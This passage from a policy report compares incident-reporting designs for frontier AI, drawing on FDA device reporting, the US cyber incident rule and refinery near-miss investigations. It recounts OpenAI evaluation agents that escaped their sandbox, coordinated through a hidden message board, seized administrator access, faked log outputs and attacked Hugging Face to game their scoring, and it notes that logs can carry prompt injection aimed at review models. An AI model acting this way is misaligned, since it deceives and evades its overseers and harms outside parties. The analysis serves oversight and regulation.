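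Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much a missed event costs. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, the broad trigger costs the agency about $1.1 million more and catches six additional important events, at about $190,000 each. That would be too much to spend on catching billing errors. But if each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a billion-dollar disaster that a report would let someone prevent, the expected saving would be $1 million per event. When misses cost that much, a trigger with low precision is worth using, even after counting the time companies spend writing the reports.

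The narrow trigger works better if the agency can't hire the reviewers that the broad trigger requires. One person could read about 87 of the broad trigger's 509 reports. If those were chosen at random, the reviewer would find one or two important events, fewer than the three that the narrow trigger delivers. The agency would need about two reviewers for the broad trigger to match the narrow one. Banks' suspicious activity reports have the same problem when investigators use them as alerts.

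Precision also depends on how common important events are. If 100 of the 10,000 events were important instead of ten, the same broad trigger would have a precision of about 15 percent. Precision could therefore fall because the industry has become safer rather than because companies have started filing worthless reports.

An agency can estimate precision from the reports it holds, but it can't see the events that went unreported, so it will tend to notice the problems caused by a low threshold more than those caused by a high one. Random audits may not reveal what it missed. Under the narrow trigger, seven important events lie among nearly 10,000 unreported ones, and an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding any of them. Checking events that fell just below the threshold would make more sense.

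### Device reports in the United States

The FDA's rule on medical devices has a broad trigger because it requires manufacturers to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) counted about 4.4 million manufacturer reports between September 2019 and the end of 2022. About 65 percent concerned malfunctions, 35 percent injuries and 0.3 percent deaths. Without the malfunction trigger, the FDA would have received about a third as many reports, but it would have learned of some faults only after they had injured someone.

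Manufacturers filed about 71 percent of these reports within the 30 days allowed and took more than six months to file about 9 percent. The FDA also warns that reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or biased, and that they can't be used to calculate how often a device fails. These findings show a limit of the formula, which counts a report about a lethal fault as a success even if it arrives too late to help anyone. They don't give the system's precision, because calculating that would require someone to judge which reports mattered.

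### The US cyber incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is one of the few new reporting mandates with an official forecast of how many reports it would produce. Once a final rule takes effect, organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

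When CISA proposed its incident reporting rule in April 2024, it estimated that 316,244 organisations would file about 25,500 reports in the first year and 210,525 over eight years. It had no comparable programme to draw on, so it assumed that 5 percent of the organisations would report an incident each year. Lower and higher assumptions gave totals from 83,760 to 463,850. Covering all 13.2 million organisations in critical infrastructure sectors would have produced about 5.3 million reports, but CISA rejected that option as too expensive for the extra benefit.

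The proposal requires a broad range of organisations to report a fairly narrow set of incidents. An incident is reportable only if it actually has one of four effects, such as disrupting an organisation's operations or causing a substantial loss of data confidentiality. Blocked phishing emails and failed break-ins don't count. CISA acknowledged good arguments for covering potential harm, but concluded that Congress's wording limited the rule to actual effects.

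CISA expected organisations to spend $1.4 billion because of the rule, but only about $79 million of that on filling in reports. Nearly three-quarters of the total would go on reading the rule, including by millions of organisations it didn't apply to. For a law that covers this many organisations, making it obvious who has to comply saves more than narrowing the list of reportable events.

Many commenters warned CISA that too many reports would hide the important ones. The agency replied that it was "less concerned about receiving too many reports" than about receiving too few, because technology could help it manage large volumes and because analysts need many reports to tell a coordinated campaign from isolated attacks. The second reason is a fair criticism of the precision formula, which classifies each report as important or unimportant on its own. Fifty reports of the same odd login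 could together reveal an attack, even if each looked unimportant. CISA's confidence in technology is harder to assess because the system hadn't yet handled any reports.

CISA's rule would cost companies and the government about $245 million a year. CISA did not put a total value on the benefits, but it considered using $52 million as the cost of a substantial incident. By that estimate, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about five such incidents a year, or one for roughly every 5,000 reports. A precision far below 1 percent could therefore still be acceptable.

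The rule isn't in force yet, so it hasn't prevented anything. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved the target to May 2026. An official told CyberScoop that the delay would give the agency time to consider reducing the burden on industry, after many comments asked for a narrower scope. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the May target then slipped to September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) adds that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security contributed to the delays.

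The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The text sent for review is not public, so it was unclear in October how much CISA had changed the proposal (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

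A broad rule produces no reports during the years it is in dispute. A narrower proposal might have taken effect sooner, although it would not have fixed the overlap with other federal rules that commenters also objected to. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which relies on the term "critical safety incident". Khan points out that four years after CIRCIA passed, there was still no settled definition of what organisations must report under it.

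CISA's forecasting method would not work for frontier AI. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If 5 percent of them had a reportable incident each year, the regulator would receive one report every four years. That estimate is plainly wrong given what happened in the summer of 2026. With so few companies, the number of reports will depend almost entirely on what the law treats as an event and how companies count events.

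### Ways to adjust a threshold

The simplest way to reduce the number of reports is to set a minimum severity. A law could set a low minimum for actual harm and a much higher one for possible harm, which is harder to establish. Developers would then report any serious injury, but would report a harmless event only if it could have led to a catastrophe. The law could base the threshold for harmless events on how many safeguards still worked, instead of requiring developers to estimate the possible harm.

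CISA's threshold for reporting is a "substantial" incident, which it declined to define numerically. A public website going down for a few minutes would not normally qualify, but the same outage might if the organisation provides email through that website. This flexibility suits a law that covers both hospitals and dams. It also means each organisation has to judge within 72 hours whether an incident qualifies, so CISA encourages those that are unsure to report or to call and ask.

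Closed lists remove most of that judgement, but they cover only events the drafters thought of. CISA listed effects and refused to limit reports to known attack methods, because one purpose of its rule is to discover new methods. An AI law could likewise cover any escape from a sandbox to the internet, not only escapes by the route OpenAI's agents took.

Agencies can also ask for short notices first and request details only on the most worrying events. Suppose the broad trigger produces 509 one-page notices, each taking an hour to read. Reviewers pick the most worrying 100, ask those companies for details and spend 20 hours on each. Total review time falls from about 10,200 hours to about 2,500, or the work of one and a half reviewers. If those 100 include eight of the nine important events, the agency still finds five more than it would under the narrow trigger. Companies save time too,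 because the later details often take longer to provide than the first notice. CISA expects a first incident report to take three hours and a supplementary report seven and a half.

This works only if the first notice contains enough information for a reviewer to rank it. In November CISA added more specific questions to its voluntary reporting form and adopted the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, for describing attacks. An AI company could state in its notice which safeguards failed, which still worked, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether the model is still running. An agency could turn the answers into a provisional score, as European aviation authorities do after a near miss, and correct it later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage AI incident information among the early choices that will shape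 how California manages risks for years.

### Is it one incident or 1,200?

A reporting threshold also needs to define what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face intrusion could be counted as anywhere from one incident to more than 17,000.

| What counts as one incident | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each automated action against Hugging Face | More than 17,000 | The agency receives thousands of duplicates |
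| Each agent that found the message board | About 1,200 | Includes agents that didn't join the attack |
| Each agent that joined the attack | About 700 | Depends on how the developer divides work among agents |
| Each outside organisation attacked | 1 | An escape that reaches nobody counts as zero |
| Each underlying cause | 1 or more | The developer decides what the cause was |

CISA's proposal mostly counts incidents by victim. If attackers break into a cloud provider and use that access to reach 300 covered customers, each customer has to report, even if the effect on each was small, because CISA wants to know how far the attack spread. Counting by victim suits AI less well because an organisation may not know that an AI agent broke into its systems, and some of the most informative events have no victim.

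One report for each series of connected events would be more practical. Events could count as connected if they involve the same model, exploit the same weakness and form part of the same activity. The report would state how many agents took part, what they did and whom they affected, and the developer would update it as the investigation continued. If the agents defeated another safeguard or reached another organisation, the developer would have to send an urgent update, so that it couldn't hide a growing problem in an existing report.

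The severity threshold should then apply to the whole series. An agent that leaves a note for another agent or sends a few requests to an outside server has done very little. A developer that assessed 700 agents one at a time might find that none of them reached the threshold, because separate assessments would leave out the coordination, which was much of what made the event alarming.

The unit also affects comparisons between companies. A developer that runs a million agents will have more incidents than one that runs a thousand, even if its agents behave better. An agency that publishes totals should also publish how much each company's agents were used, because otherwise the totals will mostly measure the size of each company's deployment.

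### Millions of log entries

Aviation reports usually begin with a person who noticed something, but AI reports could begin with software that checks every action an agent takes. If a developer's agents take 50 million actions a day and its monitor flags one in 1,000, there would be 50,000 flags a day, or about 18 million a year. If each flag took 20 hours to review, the work would occupy more than 200,000 people full-time. Most of the flags would be for permission errors and other trivial problems.

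Nobody proposes sending every flag to a regulator, but a law has to specify when a developer must assess one. If the duty begins only when an employee investigates, the developer can avoid it by investigating less. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the founder of the AI Incident Database, describes companies that already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, but don't call them incidents, partly for fear of lawsuits. A law could require developers to group their flags, examine the most serious groups and check a random sample of the rest.

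AI systems are the obvious tool for this work, and they may help more by removing duplicates than by filtering slightly better. Suppose that 100 of the 18 million flags matter, and that an AI system keeps 95 of them and rejects 99.9 percent of the others. It would still pass on about 18,000 unimportant flags, so only about 0.5 percent of the flags it passed on would matter. Reading them all would take more than 200 full-time staff. If another system then grouped these flags by cause, and each problem had produced 50 of them on average, about 370 problems would be left, which four or five people could review.

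It is hard to know how much such a system misses, because so few important events are available to test it on. If it catches all ten known cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, since a system that catches 74 percent of cases has a 5 percent chance of catching ten in a row. The known cases are also old, and a system trained on past reports may rank a new kind of failure low because it resembles none of those reports.

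Logs and reports can also be written to mislead the model that reads them. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own logs, and an agent could insert text that manipulates the model reading the log, a form of prompt injection. Companies could also learn which phrases give a report a low score. An agency can limit the damage by using AI to set the order in which people read reports and having people check a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

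### Where to set the first threshold

AI regulators are not yet close to being overwhelmed by reports. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have made public at most a few dozen cases in 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Forty cases at 20 hours each would take one reviewer less than six months.

However, the number of published cases is a poor guide to the number of events. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 similar runs would have about 1,900 events. The institute's tests may have been unusually likely to provoke such behaviour, so this estimate could be far too high. Still, developers choose which cases to publish, and their monitors miss others, so the true number is probably well above a few dozen.

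Starting with a broad trigger and narrowing it later has a practical advantage over the reverse, which the California report recommended. An agency that has collected 500 reports under a broad trigger can work out which of them a narrower one would have excluded, and whether any of those mattered. It couldn't work out what a narrow trigger had missed from the 13 reports collected under it. With only a handful of companies to cover, starting broad would also take fairly little work, especially if most reports were one-page notices.

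The agency would need authority to both raise and lower the threshold. CIRCIA lets CISA raise its threshold but not lower it below the minimum that Congress set, so CISA could not add near misses even if they proved useful. The threshold will probably need revision, since McGregor writes that after eight years the AI Incident Database is still refining its criteria for accepting cases.

He would have governments begin with AI security incidents, because governments have decades of experience collecting security data and companies resist this less than the collection of evidence of harm. A law limited to security incidents would be easier to pass, and it would cover agents that break into other companies' systems. It would probably leave out an agent that mistakenly deletes a hospital's treatment schedule using a password its own developer gave it.

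## Periodic summary reports instead of single-event reports

A law can cover minor events without requiring a separate report on each one. Companies can instead file a summary report, usually every three months, that describes a group of similar events and states how many there were. The FDA has accepted summary reports for medical devices since the late 1990s. Its first programme hid millions of reports from the public, but its second has rules that an AI law could borrow.

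### How sixty malfunctions become three reports

The current programme began in August 2018 under the FDA order *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018). It covers malfunctions that manufacturers must report even though nobody was hurt. Manufacturers must still report each death and serious injury individually.

Suppose a company learns of 60 such malfunctions between January and March. The display froze on 45 model A devices and 14 model B devices, and the battery of one model A device overheated, a problem the company has never reported before. Each summary can cover only one combination of brand, model and problem code (a standard label for what went wrong), so the company files two summaries by 30 April, one for each model's frozen displays. It files a separate report on the battery within 30 days of learning about it.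 If the company learns in May that one of the frozen model A displays seriously injured a patient, it must report that injury individually and reduce the count in the model A summary from 45 to 44.

The battery needs its own report because it is a new type of malfunction. Once the company has reported it, later cases can go into summaries. Four other conditions require individual reports:

- the malfunction required urgent action to prevent substantial harm to public health, and the FDA is not yet satisfied that the company has dealt with it
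- the malfunction has led to a recall that the company had to report to the FDA
- the FDA has told manufacturers that it needs individual reports to address a public health problem
- the FDA has barred the company from the programme, for example for breaking reporting rules

The FDA also decides which device types are eligible. It generally excludes types that have existed for less than two years because it wants prompt, detailed reports while a technology is new.

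Summaries reduce companies' work by less than they reduce the number of reports, because companies must still investigate every malfunction and the FDA estimates that submitting a report takes only six minutes. The agency probably gains more, because its staff no longer have to read 45 nearly identical accounts. But it receives the information later. If a company discovers a malfunction on 1 January, an individual report would reach the FDA by the end of that month, while a summary might not arrive until 30 April.

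Some commenters on the proposal feared that the FDA would lose critical information. The agency replied that each summary must describe the malfunction and the company's investigation in about as much detail as an individual report. Based on a pilot and its earlier experience with summaries, it expected them to be as effective as individual reports for monitoring these devices.

### The reports that doctors couldn't see

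That earlier experience was mostly with Alternative Summary Reporting, which began in 1997. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler says about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". The FDA therefore exempted some manufacturers from filing individual reports of well-known problems and let them send spreadsheets instead. Shuren counts 108 of these exemptions in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

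The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database that doctors use to check a device's record. After a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix operation, surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

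The programme covered injuries as well as near misses. In the first nine months of 2018 it took in more than 190,000 injury reports, about four-fifths of the total, and 45,000 malfunction reports, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. Journalists at the international investigative consortium ICIJ revealed that breast implant makers had reported thousands of apparent injuries through summaries, and later FDA disclosures raised the number to more than 350,000.

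The FDA defended the programme by saying that summaries of familiar problems left its staff more time to look for new ones. It had started to phase out the programme in 2017, when it began requiring a public companion report with the number of events in each summary. In June 2019, three months after the KFF Health News investigation, it revoked the last exemptions and published the old data, which MedTech Dive puts at more than six million reports.

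Much of the harm came from secrecy, because nobody outside the FDA could notice a pattern that its staff had missed or tolerated. The FDA had received the stapler reports for almost two decades, but it began a review of stapler safety only after journalists revealed how many reports there were. By October 2021 it had tightened its oversight of the devices. The timing suggests that publishing the numbers did more to prompt the FDA to act than collecting them, although it might have acted eventually anyway.

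Summaries also distorted the public figures. Medtronic, the leading stapler company, reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Anyone who relied on MAUDE could have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous. Under a separate exemption for lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file what looked like a single injury report but had a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries attached. The current programme reduces this risk by requiring each summary to state the number of events in its first sentence, but researchers who count reports instead of events will still undercount.

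### When a rise becomes reportable

Under European law, a change in the rate of incidents can trigger a report. Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the device regulation with the "might have led" test, requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. The requirement applies only if the increase could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the resulting risk to people is unacceptable. The manufacturer compares the new rate with the one it predicted in its technical documentation, according to Advisera's *Trend reporting*.

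Suppose a manufacturer has 8,000 pumps in use and predicts two minor incidents per 1,000 pumps each quarter, or 16 in all. If incidents occur independently, the standard deviation, which measures normal variation, is the square root of 16, or 4. The manufacturer sets a control limit and treats any number of incidents above it as a significant rise. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the statistical method, and that choice greatly affects which rises count as significant.

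| Control limit | False alarms if the rate hasn't changed | Chance per quarter of detecting a 50 percent rise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 incidents (two standard deviations above 16) | About one quarter in 45 | 45 percent |
| 28 incidents (three standard deviations above 16) | About one quarter in 450 | 18 percent |

With the higher limit, the manufacturer would take almost a year and a half on average to notice that incidents had become 50 percent more common. With the lower limit, it would notice in about half a year but would get ten times as many false alarms.

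The manufacturer must also know how many pumps are in use. Thirty incidents would exceed either limit for 8,000 pumps. If sales had raised the number in use to 12,500, the manufacturer would expect 25 incidents, and 30 would be unremarkable.

The manufacturer chooses both the prediction and the method, so it could predict a high rate and never have to report a rise. Authorities can partly check its related decision to leave an incident for trend reporting. The manufacturer must explain why it considers the incident minor or expected, and under European Union rules an authority that disagrees can demand an individual report.

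American medical device reports don't show how much a device is used, so the number of events can't be turned into a rate. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database* found 1,016 adverse events involving magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children's spines. The manufacturer did not provide the number of children who had the rods. An earlier source put it at 3,000, and the researchers guessed that another 3,000 had received them since, which made about one event for every six children. If only another 1,000 had received them, the rate would have been about one for every four children.

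### California's summaries of internal use

SB 53 already requires periodic summaries from AI companies, but these cover risk assessments rather than events. According to the reporting portal of Cal OES, California's emergency office, a large frontier developer must send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing.

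The law doesn't prescribe a format. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it requires a developer's assessment of internal use to address the risk that models will get around the company's oversight. A summary might therefore describe how the company tested for this, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and what safeguards it has, without stating how often anything went wrong. A developer whose agents tried to leave their sandbox 500 times in a quarter and one whose agents never tried could both report a low risk of catastrophe.

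Very little is publicly known about compliance. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly report, but the report only has to cover critical safety incidents. The portal doesn't show how many summaries companies have filed.

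SB 53's public duties are easier to check than its confidential summaries. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group could make that accusation because anyone can see whether a public document exists. If a developer stopped sending its confidential summaries, only the emergency office would know, and the stapler reports show the danger of relying on one agency to notice.

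### Counting near misses per million agent hours

An AI law could instead require quarterly counts of events such as escape attempts that a safeguard blocked. Each count would need a denominator, such as a million hours of agents' running time. A single company-wide rate could still mislead, because it could rise or fall as the company used more of one kind of agent, even if no kind of agent behaved differently.

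| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in hacking tests | 30 attempts in 1 million hours (30 per million) | 30 attempts in 1 million hours (30 per million) |
| Agents doing office work | 10 attempts in 20 million hours (0.5 per million) | 50 attempts in 100 million hours (0.5 per million) |
| All agents | 40 attempts in 21 million hours (1.9 per million) | 80 attempts in 101 million hours (0.8 per million) |

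The company's overall rate falls by more than half only because it sold more office agents. A regulator would need separate rates for different kinds of work and levels of access. Hours are also an imperfect unit because an agent that runs twice as fast can do twice as much in an hour. Calculating rates per million actions would avoid that problem if companies agreed on what an action was.

Companies would also need common categories for the events. The FDA recommends using the most specific problem codes available, such as "insulation issue" instead of "electrical issue", because broad categories can hide the cause. AI companies' summary reports could separate attempts to reach the internet from attempts to obtain a password or switch off monitoring. They should also record whether the first safeguard or a later one stopped each attempt, because a rising share of attempts reaching the last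 safeguard would be a warning even if the total were falling.

A falling count might also mean that a company has become worse at detecting attempts. Suppose it plants test violations in its logs to check its monitor. In one quarter the monitor catches 80 percent of them and records 40 real attempts, which implies about 50 in all. In the next it catches 50 percent and records 30, so the count falls even though the implied total rises to about 60. A summary should therefore include the monitor's results on planted violations, although these don't measure how well it catches agents that hide in ways nobody has thought to test.

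An independent auditor would have to check the figures, since a company's reputation could depend on them. The auditor could recount the events in a randomly chosen week, using logs that the agents couldn't alter. California is starting to build this profession. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two newly signed laws. One creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. It also presents November's recommendations to expand incident reporting and to require independent testing throughout development. Audited counts would fit both recommendations.

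A control limit like the European one would be harder to apply to AI. Developers often replace a model before they have enough quarters of data to establish its normal rate. Agents also don't misbehave independently. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would have exceeded almost any limit, but they were all part of one connected series of events. Companies could apply the limit to the number of such series, and compare each new model with its predecessor on the same kinds of work.

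Quarterly summaries would also be too slow for the most dangerous events. On the FDA's schedule, the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May 2026 would have appeared in a summary due on 31 July, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A count would not have revealed the message board either, because it shows how often agents misbehaved, not how they worked together.

Summaries are better suited to attempts that a law would otherwise leave out, such as those the first safeguard stops. An agent that got past a safeguard would still require an immediate report, as would the first case of any new kind of attempt, following the FDA's rule for new malfunctions. The FDA's two-year wait for new types of device would be harder to copy, because few kinds of AI agent have existed that long and a new model may fail in ways its predecessor never did. A shorter wait might work, with individual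 reports for a model's first three months of use and summaries after that.

An agency could publish each company's rates and keep the descriptions confidential, so that outside researchers could notice a rise without attackers learning how an AI agent had tried to escape. Publication would give companies another reason to monitor less closely, so the agency would have to audit their monitoring as carefully as their counts.

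## Investigating near misses inside the company instead of reporting them

A law can require a company to investigate each near miss, fix the problems it finds and keep the records, without requiring it to send a regulator anything, even a quarterly count. US refineries and chemical plants have had a duty like this since 1992.

### The process safety rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety standard for sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (m) of the standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one.

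Suppose a pump seal fails at a refinery and releases a cloud of propane, which disperses before anything ignites it. The company must start investigating within 48 hours. Its team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the incident involved the contractor's work. The Washington Administrative Code's *Incident investigation* sets the same team requirements in nearly identical words. The team's report must describe the incident, the factors that contributed to it and the team's recommendations. The company must promptly resolve the recommendations, document what it did and go through the report with the workers whose jobs it affects. It must keep the report for five years, according to J. J. Keller's *Accident investigation under OSHA*.

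The paragraph doesn't require the company to send any of this to OSHA, although an inspector can ask for the report. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule to protect the public around such sites. As of June 2026, that rule still covered near misses and set the same 48-hour limit, according to the eCFR's *Incident investigation*.

"Could reasonably have" is a counterfactual test, about as vague as the ones in medical device law. The vagueness matters less here because a company that investigates a doubtful case uses some of its engineers' time but doesn't have to report anything to a regulator. But a company that wrongly dismisses an event may leave no file for an inspector to find. The FDA requires device manufacturers to record their decisions not to report, but the process safety rule has no equivalent requirement.

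The duty to report to the Chemical Safety Board is much narrower. The board is a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't fine anyone. Since 2020 companies have had to tell it within eight hours about any accidental release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or does at least $1 million in property damage. The propane cloud did none of these, so the company would not have to report it to the board, although environmental laws might require a report if enough propane had escaped. In 2025 the White House proposed closing the board.

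### Near misses that companies knew about

In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid flowed into a drum and out of a stack open to the air. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases from the same stack, and found that most restarts had overfilled the tower. The refinery had not investigated most of these events, even though the process safety rule required it to investigate near misses. Telling the regulator might not have helped, because OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but dropped the citation in a settlement.

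Chevron's experts studied the danger of corrosion at its refinery in Richmond, California, and in 2009 they recommended inspecting every section of a type of pipe prone to it. The refinery had not done so by August 2012, when one of these pipes ruptured, causing a vapour cloud and a fire. Nineteen workers escaped from the cloud, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment.

These cases show that companies sometimes ignore a duty to investigate or the findings of their own experts. The cases can't establish how often this happens, because the board studies accidents and has no count of the explosions that internal investigations prevented.

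### OpenAI's investigations before the attack

OpenAI investigated two warnings in the two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had protocols for AI safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) quotes a November 2025 survey response in which OpenAI said it was improving these protocols.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the company's research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using the internal software package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaw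 and told the software's maker about it. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI would have met a 48-hour deadline for starting an investigation both times. The investigations failed because investigators treated the problem as a software flaw. Fixing that flaw didn't change the agents' reasons for looking for flaws, and the agents found another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board.

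For this reason, the rule about who joins the team matters more for AI than the deadline. A security engineer can explain how an agent got administrator access, but the team may also need someone who studies model behaviour to explain why the agent tried to get it. OpenAI has since said that these incidents can require people from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams, and it is writing criteria for when staff must escalate an incident.

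Fixing an AI system may also be harder than fixing a refinery. The agents that built the July message board ran on a research model that had trained while an earlier board was in use. Rebuilding the package service gave OpenAI an empty board, but it couldn't remove anything the model had learned from the earlier board.

### The terms of the outside investigation

After the attack, OpenAI invited METR to study it with a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), sets out the terms of the study.

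OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The terms excluded:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
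- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

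Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Even reading eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved.

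They still learned a good deal. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. They could have submitted the codes, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Removing the impossible tasks might therefore have removed the main motive for the attack, which hiding the answers better would not have done. A company could hardly have included this finding in a report due within 72 hours.

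The exclusions matter most for the question of what OpenAI should have done in May, June and early July, because the public has only the company's own account of those decisions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR, which took part in the investigation, acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction.

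### Keeping the evidence

The process safety rule requires a company to keep its investigation report, but not the raw data behind it. An AI rule would need to cover the logs too, because without them nobody could check whether the report's conclusion was mistaken.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that evidence can be incomplete or unreliable. The outside team saw no messages from 26 June to 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new, empty copy of the package service. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old copy's storage, so those messages may still exist. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, and at least 7 percent of them contained outputs that agents had faked, though the fakes the team found were all small, obvious tests. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had administrator access to the machines that held it. The team thought it unlikely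 that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA addresses some of these problems with ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It recommends that developers score the severity of incidents and near misses, run drills, check that their monitors work, and verify and strengthen containment before restarting their agents. It also recommends that they coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports.

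The practice on restarting agents goes beyond the process safety rule, which doesn't require a plant to stay shut until its investigation ends. It also fits what went wrong in July, when OpenAI blocked the known routes out and restarted within two days. A serious attempt to break the rebuilt service before 7 July might have found the next route. But a developer under pressure to finish an evaluation can ignore a voluntary practice.

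GovAI would make much of this compulsory. Its September brief recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to write plans to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had carried them out, a check that Chevron's refinery lacked. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same password for the package service, so no one could tell from the password which agent had used it.

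Because keeping every log for five years would be expensive, a law could require developers to keep all agent logs for 90 days, and to keep the relevant ones for five years once an investigation begins. Ninety days would have covered the gap between the May message boards and the discovery of the attack in July, and probably the time Anthropic took to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The developer should store the logs where its agents can't reach them, along with a copy of the model that investigators can question under supervision. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, which was a sensible precaution but kept outsiders from testing their explanations of the attack on it.

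### Three designs for AI

A legislature that wanted internal investigations could leave them entirely to companies, let an agency inspect the files, or require companies to report the most serious cases.

| | Internal only | Inspection on demand | Escalation of the gravest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency receives | Nothing | Any file it asks for | A report on each grave case |
| OpenAI's discovery on 5 July | Stays in the company | Reaches the agency only if it asks | Reaches the agency if administrator access counts as grave |
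| How other developers learn | Only if the company tells them | Only if the agency reads the file and warns them | Through the agency, but only about grave cases |
| Main weakness | Nobody checks the work | The agency may not know what to ask for | The company grades its own events |

A law that only required companies to investigate near misses internally would be the easiest to pass and would discourage candour the least. But OpenAI already investigated its near misses, so such a law would have changed little in July. Outsiders would also still have to uncover incidents that companies didn't disclose. Mission Local recounts that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

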